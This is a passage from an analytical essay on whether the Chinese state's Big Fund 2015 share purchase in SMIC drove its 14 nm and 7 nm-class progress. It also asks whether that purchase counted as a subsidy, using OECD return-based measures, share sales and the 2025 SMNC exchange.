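The most obvious rival explanation for SMIC's progress to 14 nm is the arrival of Liang Mong Song, who became co-chief executive in October 2017. He had been a senior research manager at TSMC and then helped Samsung develop its 14 nm process. SMIC had worked on 14 nm for more than two years before he came, and it began production about two years after. Shang-yi Chiang, a former head of research at TSMC, was also on SMIC's board by March 2018.

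Liang's effect is hard to separate from the fund's because the agreement to finance SMSC came only three months after he arrived. Each probably depended on the other, since SMIC could not have made 14 nm chips in volume without a plant, and the plant would have been of little use without a working process. But the money cannot explain Liang's skill or be explained by his arrival. The money for SMSC came from the 2018 agreement, not the 2015 purchase.

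Customers mattered more as the chips became smaller. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until US controls cut it off in late 2020. It then needed a Chinese manufacturer and had reason to accept one with higher costs. Chinese customers, including those in Hong Kong, provided 48% of SMIC's revenue in 2015. China's share was 90.8% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026). SMIC's factories had run at 93.7% of capacity in the previous quarter, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

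SMIC also needed foreign machines, which state money helped to buy but could not have replaced. Tom's Hardware attributed SMIC's three 7 nm-class processes to equipment bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools. Patel and colleagues noted that some older scanners from the Dutch company ASML can make 7 nm chips and that the rules still allowed them at certain SMIC sites.

SMIC also had other sources of finance. In December 2017 it raised about US$330 million by selling shares to outside investors, not much less than the Big Fund had paid in 2015. Investors may have been more willing to buy because the state backed the company, so SMIC might not have been able to raise the same amount without the fund.

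### The limits set by machines and export controls

The machine SMIC most lacked was an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, and more money could not buy one. Leading chipmakers print their finest layers with EUV light, which has a much shorter wavelength than the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of older scanners. SMIC ordered an EUV scanner in 2018 from ASML, the only company that sells them, but the Dutch government did not license its export.

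SMIC works around this by multiplying the lines its older scanners print. For the fins of its N+3 transistors, Ahmad and Wagner inferred that it first prints a pattern that repeats every 128 nm. It then coats both sides of each line and removes the original line, leaving the coatings as twice as many lines, 64 nm apart. It repeats the process to reach 32 nm. Every round adds steps and chances for misalignment, so costs rise and yields tend to fall. An analyst at TechInsights expected significant yield problems at N+3 for this reason. Epoch AI thinks SMIC will not get past a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

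On 18 December 2020 the US Commerce Department placed SMIC on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling it US technology. The department said it would by default refuse licences for items needed only to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge other applications case by case. In October 2022 it restricted sales to any Chinese factory making logic chips at 16/14 nm or below. SMIC had already reached 14 nm when the main controls began, and it developed its 7 nm-class processes largely under them.

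In listing SMIC, the Commerce Department cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology is meant to serve the armed forces, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and military-linked organisations. It did not cite the Big Fund's shareholding. Two weeks earlier, the Defense Department had put SMIC on a separate list of Chinese military companies. The law behind that list covered companies affiliated with a Chinese ministry, so state ownership could have been a reason for including SMIC, but the public announcement did not mention the fund. There is no good evidence that the 2015 purchase led to the controls on SMIC.

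### Does the 2015 stake deserve the credit?

The best argument for crediting the 2015 stake is that it began a long relationship. It gave the fund a director and a pre-emptive right, which the fund used in 2018. By then the fund knew the company well and had a large holding whose value depended on SMIC's success, so it had good reason to help pay for SMSC, where SMIC first made 14 nm chips in volume. On this view, the US$400 million mattered mainly because it made the next few billion dollars of investment more likely.

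But other state investors financed SMIC's plants without first becoming major shareholders in SMIC. The Beijing companies did so in 2013, before the Big Fund existed. The Shanghai fund put US$800 million into SMSC in the same round as the Big Fund, and SMIC classed the Shanghai fund as an independent third party. Phase II committed US$1.5 billion to SMSC two months before it bought shares in the Shanghai listing. The state wanted a domestic 14 nm plant by 2020 and had few companies to choose from, so the Big Fund would probably have backed SMSC even if it had never bought SMIC shares.

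SMIC's 14 nm production is therefore much easier to credit to the 2018 and 2020 investments in SMSC than to the 2015 purchase. It is harder to credit any of this money for the 7 nm-class chips, because those also depended on Liang's engineers, foreign scanners and Huawei's need for a supplier after 2020. The 2015 money most likely let SMIC expand somewhat faster and with less debt. Crediting it with more would require evidence that SMIC would otherwise have delayed its 14 nm work, and SMIC has published none.

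## Was the purchase a subsidy, and what has the state got back?

The Big Fund could have subsidised SMIC in 2015 either by overpaying for the shares or by accepting a low return on them. Whether the purchase looks like a subsidy depends on which of these one checks.

### The price

For a listed company, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Government support in industrial sectors* (2023) suggests treating any amount a government pays above the market share price as a benefit to the company. The Big Fund paid HK$0.0507 a share less than the market close. On 4.7 billion shares, the discount came to about HK$238 million (US$31 million), which the fund gained at the expense of SMIC's other shareholders. Companies often sell large blocks of new shares at a discount, so the fund's bargain was not unusual.

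By this measure the purchase was not a subsidy. The measure's weakness is that investors already knew in February 2015 that the state wanted a strong domestic foundry and had set up a fund to pay for one. If that knowledge had raised SMIC's share price, state support had helped raise the price the fund paid.

The market price also does not show whether private investors would have bought US$400 million of new shares. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government's share purchase confers a benefit only if it is inconsistent with private investors' usual practice. SMIC sold shares to outside investors in December 2017, so it is plausible that it could have sold shares to private investors in 2015, but by 2017 it already had the fund's backing.

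### The return

The OECD calls state shareholdings "below-market equity" when they earn less than private investors would accept. Sauvage and Steidl (2022), in *China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective*, define it by returns that are consistently too low, so one bad year is not enough. The company benefits because it can keep investing or making losses with capital that a private owner might have withheld.

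To measure this, one needs to know what return a private investor would have required. The OECD uses two benchmarks. One is the average return in the company's industry. The other comes from the capital asset pricing model, a standard formula in finance:

required return = safe interest rate + beta × market premium

The market premium is the extra return investors expect from shares in general, and beta measures how strongly a particular share moves with the market. If the safe rate is 2%, beta is 1.3 and the premium is 6%, the required return is 9.8%.

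SMIC's 2015 profit was about 7.6% of its shareholders' average equity, the accounting value of what they owned. If a private investor would have required a 10% return, the shortfall was 2.4 percentage points, or about US$10 million a year on the fund's US$400 million. The 10% is only illustrative. At 8%, the shortfall would be less than US$2 million a year, and at 15% it would be about US$30 million.

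SMIC's returns have not risen much since. SMIC reported a return on equity of 3.1% for the first half of 2026, or roughly 6% a year, up from 1.5% in the first half of 2025. Excluding one-off gains, the 2026 figure was 2.0%. SMIC's operations still return less than the 10% a year that a state shareholder might want.

### The OECD's estimates for SMIC

The OECD used its method to estimate, in *Measuring distortions in international markets* (2019), that 21 large chip companies received more than US$50 billion of government support from 2014 to 2018. About a third went to Intel, Samsung and TSMC, but these are very large companies. SMIC received the most relative to its size, with support worth over 40% of its revenue, according to TechNode (2019). Grants, tax breaks and similar help came to almost 7% of its revenue. SMIC also received US$695 million of below-market loans over the five years.

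Below-market equity probably accounts for most of the rest. Even if the whole US$695 million in loans counts as support, it averages US$139 million a year, about 7% of SMIC's 2014 revenue. That leaves about 26% of revenue, or nearly two-thirds of total support, for equity. The best-known figure for state support to SMIC therefore depends mainly on the kind of support that is hardest to measure. The OECD put below-market equity for the six state-invested companies in the sample at between US$5 billion and US$15 billion.

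The OECD's estimate for SMIC, 26% of revenue, is also much larger than the example above would suggest. SMIC's shareholders' equity was about US$3.3 billion in 2015. With a required return of 10%, the shortfall on all of it that year would be US$80 million, or roughly 4% of revenue. To reach 26%, the OECD must have used a higher required return, found much weaker returns in other years, or counted more capital, such as the state money in SMIC's joint ventures. Its estimate covers all state investment in SMIC, and only a small part of the total can come from the 2015 purchase.

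More recent OECD work covers more companies but includes less about shareholdings. OECD's *Industrial subsidies reach highest levels since the global financial crisis* (2026) ranks semiconductors among the most subsidised industries from 2005 to 2024 and reports that Chinese companies received three to eight times as much support as companies in OECD countries. But the extra support in China consisted mainly of grants and cheap loans, and OECD's *How governments back the largest manufacturing firms* (2025) lists only grants, tax concessions and below-market borrowings as types of subsidy. Under that definition, the fund's share purchase would not count as a subsidy.

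### American complaints and Chinese replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies, took a broader view in a filing to the US government about China's trade commitments, listing "equity infusions from government ministries" and from state-owned companies among China's chip subsidies. Its members compete with Chinese chipmakers, and it did not calculate what any particular investment was worth to the recipient.

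In December 2025 the US Trade Representative found that China's efforts to dominate the chip industry were unreasonable and burdened US commerce. It announced an additional tariff on Chinese chips but set the rate at zero until June 2027. The finding concerned Chinese policy as a whole and does not settle whether the Big Fund's purchase of SMIC shares was a subsidy.

China called the OECD's 2026 findings one-sided (South China Morning Post, *China rejects OECD report on industrial subsidies as one-sided*). Researchers at CF40, a Chinese think tank, called the OECD's focus on subsidies flawed and outdated (Pekingnology, *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*).

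The best defence of the SMIC purchase is that the fund paid market prices. It bought at a normal discount in 2015, and in 2018 it paid the same price per share as outside investors. This is a good answer to the charge that it overpaid, but it does not address the low returns.

Another defence is that the fund was only a minority shareholder, but a minority owner can accept low returns just as a majority owner can, so the size of the stake does not determine whether the purchase was a subsidy. The OECD accepts that state ownership is not automatically a subsidy. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, notes that the 2014 strategy was for the national funds to remain minority investors. Yet the state as a whole became the majority owner of most medium-sized and large Chinese chip companies.

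Other governments also subsidise chipmakers, though this has no bearing on whether the SMIC purchase was a subsidy. Tom's Hardware's *China spending 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* reported totals for 2014 to 2023 of US$55 billion in South Korea, US$47 billion in the European Union, US$17.5 billion in Japan and US$16 billion in Taiwan. The comparison ends before the United States had paid out most of its 2022 CHIPS Act money.

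### What happened to the shares

After the 2016 share consolidation, the fund's 2015 purchases came to 740 million shares. It bought more in 2018, but by January 2026 it had 359.7 million left.

| Date | Shares held (millions, after consolidation) | Share of SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 740 | 17.6% |
| April 2018 | about 797 | about 15.8% |
| January 2026 | 359.7 | 4.50% |
| June 2026, after the SMNC exchange | 717.0 | about 8.4% |

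The fund must therefore have disposed of at least 437 million shares after April 2018, and more if it converted the US$300 million of securities it bought that year. Its percentage also fell because SMIC issued many new shares, especially in its Shanghai listing. By January 2026, 797 million shares would have been only about 10% of the company.

The dates of most of these sales are unclear. SMIC took its January figure of 359.7 million shares from a notice the fund filed on 7 January 2026. That was 5.99% of SMIC's Hong Kong-listed shares, and large shareholders in Hong Kong must report within three business days when their holding crosses a whole percentage point. The fund had probably sold some shares in the previous few days, which took it just below 6%. The rest of the sales could have come at any time in the previous seven and a half years.

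The fund paid an average of HK$6.92 per consolidated share in 2015. Over the 125 trading days before 22 January 2026, SMIC's Hong Kong shares averaged HK$67.33, almost ten times as much. That is a gain of about 25% a year, before any dividends.

At that price, the remaining shares were worth HK$24.2 billion, nearly five times what the fund had spent on SMIC shares in 2015. About HK$21.7 billion (US$2.8 billion) of this was paper profit, and selling so many shares could have pushed the price down.

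The fund's profit on the shares it had already sold depends on when it sold them. If it received an average of HK$20 each for 437 million shares, its profit was about HK$6 billion. At HK$60, the profit was about HK$23 billion. Even the lower figure exceeds the HK$5.1 billion the fund spent in 2015, so the state has probably recovered its money in cash, though this can't be confirmed without the sale prices.

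### The SMNC exchange

In September 2025 SMIC agreed to buy the remaining 49% of SMNC, its Beijing joint venture, from the Big Fund, which held 32%, and four Beijing investors. Cao reported the deal's completion in June 2026 and called it the largest merger or acquisition ever on the Star Market, the Shanghai exchange's technology board.

SMIC paid entirely in new Shanghai-listed shares. The fund received 357.3 million of them at RMB 74.20 each, a total of RMB 26.5 billion. SMIC's Shanghai shares closed at RMB 114.76 on the day of the agreement, so the fund's price was 35% below the market price. Chinese rules allowed the parties to set a price as low as 80% of the average share price over the previous 20, 60 or 120 trading days. They chose the 120-day average, which was the lowest of the three, and priced the shares at 80% of it.

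Rainbow Capital, the financial adviser SMIC hired to represent independent shareholders' interests, considered this fair. It compared the deal with five others in Shanghai. Their average discount to the 120-day price was 21%, against 20% for SMIC. But the largest of those deals involved RMB 8.2 billion of shares, a fifth of SMIC's RMB 40.6 billion. All five buyers were also in other industries, including ceramics and cars.

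Who gained depends on what SMNC was worth as well as on the discount. The appraiser, Orient Appraisal, valued all of SMNC at RMB 82.9 billion, about twice its net assets of RMB 41.8 billion. It compared the market values of three listed Chinese chip companies with their earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. After adjusting for differences between the companies, it got an average multiple of 10.35. It multiplied SMNC's earnings of RMB 6.0 billion by this figure and added RMB 20.4 billion for cash and assets outside the main business.

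The adjustments changed the valuation a great deal. Without them, the three companies' multiples averaged 13.2, which would have valued SMNC at about RMB 100 billion. Rainbow Capital accepted the adjustments and did not check the result with a second valuation method.

The fund's gain also depends on which market price one uses for the new shares. SMIC's shares are much cheaper in Hong Kong than in Shanghai, and investors cannot exchange one kind for the other. The Hong Kong average of HK$67.33 was about RMB 61, less than the contract price.

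| Basis | Value (RMB billions) |
|---|---|
| The fund's 32% of SMNC's net assets | 13.4 |
| The fund's 32% at the appraised value | 26.5 |
| New SMIC shares at the Hong Kong average price | about 22 |
| New SMIC shares at the Shanghai close on 8 September 2025 | 41.0 |

At the Shanghai price, the fund received shares worth RMB 14.5 billion (about US$2 billion) more than the appraised value of what it gave up. At the Hong Kong price, the shares were worth about RMB 4.6 billion less than that appraised value. The Shanghai price is more relevant because the fund can sell the new shares there, though not until 12 months after SMIC issued them. With 357 million shares to sell, the fund could not count on getting the full market price.

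SMIC's other shareholders did not clearly lose. Their percentage of SMIC fell, but they gained a larger claim on a profitable factory. SMIC gave the sellers new shares representing about RMB 10.3 billion of its existing net assets, and received 49% of SMNC's net assets, or RMB 20.5 billion. SMNC's 2024 profit of RMB 1.68 billion works out at about RMB 1.50 for each new share, well above SMIC's own earnings per share at the time. Even with the new shares valued at the Shanghai market price, SMIC paid about three times net assets for its stake in SMNC, while its own shares traded at six times net assets. Some of that gap is reasonable because SMNC makes older chips.

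The fund's clearest gain came from swapping its hard-to-sell stake in SMNC, a private company, for listed shares. It had committed US$1,536 million to SMNC in 2016 and 2017, and the contract price valued its stake at roughly two and a half times that. But it received no cash, so the profit is still unrealised.

SMNC also shows why the subsidy question matters more for the factories than for the 2015 share purchase. Its 2024 profit was about 4% of the net assets it reported in August 2025. Using the same illustrative 10% required return, the shortfall on the fund's 32% stake would be about RMB 800 million (US$110 million) a year, roughly eleven times the figure for the 2015 purchase. The fund eventually made up for years of low profits by exchanging its stake at twice book value. A patient private investor might have accepted that outcome, but few would have counted on it in 2016.

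### What a profit proves

In 2015 the state bought its stake in SMIC at close to the market price, and the stake became far more valuable. The fund's gains are strong evidence that the purchase was not simply a gift to the company.

Whether the purchase was a subsidy depends on what an investor could reasonably have expected in 2015, and nobody then could have counted on the shares rising tenfold. SMIC's share price has also risen much faster than its profits. In January 2026 its Shanghai shares traded at 6.7 times the company's net assets per share, although it was earning only a few per cent a year on those assets. Investors were paying for future growth, and they probably also expected the Chinese government to keep supporting SMIC and US export controls to keep bringing it customers. The state's profit on the shares is therefore weak evidence that SMIC didn't need state support, because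 the profit probably depends partly on that support.

The profit on SMIC does not show that the Big Fund's policy was worth its cost overall. The state also gave the company grants, tax breaks and cheap loans, whose cost does not appear in the fund's returns. SMIC was also only one of 23 chip companies that the fund's first phase backed between 2014 and 2019, according to the Taipei Times (2022).

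The same article, an opinion piece, noted that China's anti-corruption agency had detained at least three senior executives of the fund that year, as well as Xiao Yaqing, the minister in charge of industrial policy. Detention does not prove corruption, which would matter for the SMIC purchase only if it had influenced the choice of company or the terms. The 2015 price shows no sign of this, since it was slightly below the market price. Outsiders would find it harder to check the fund's investments in unlisted companies, which had no market price.
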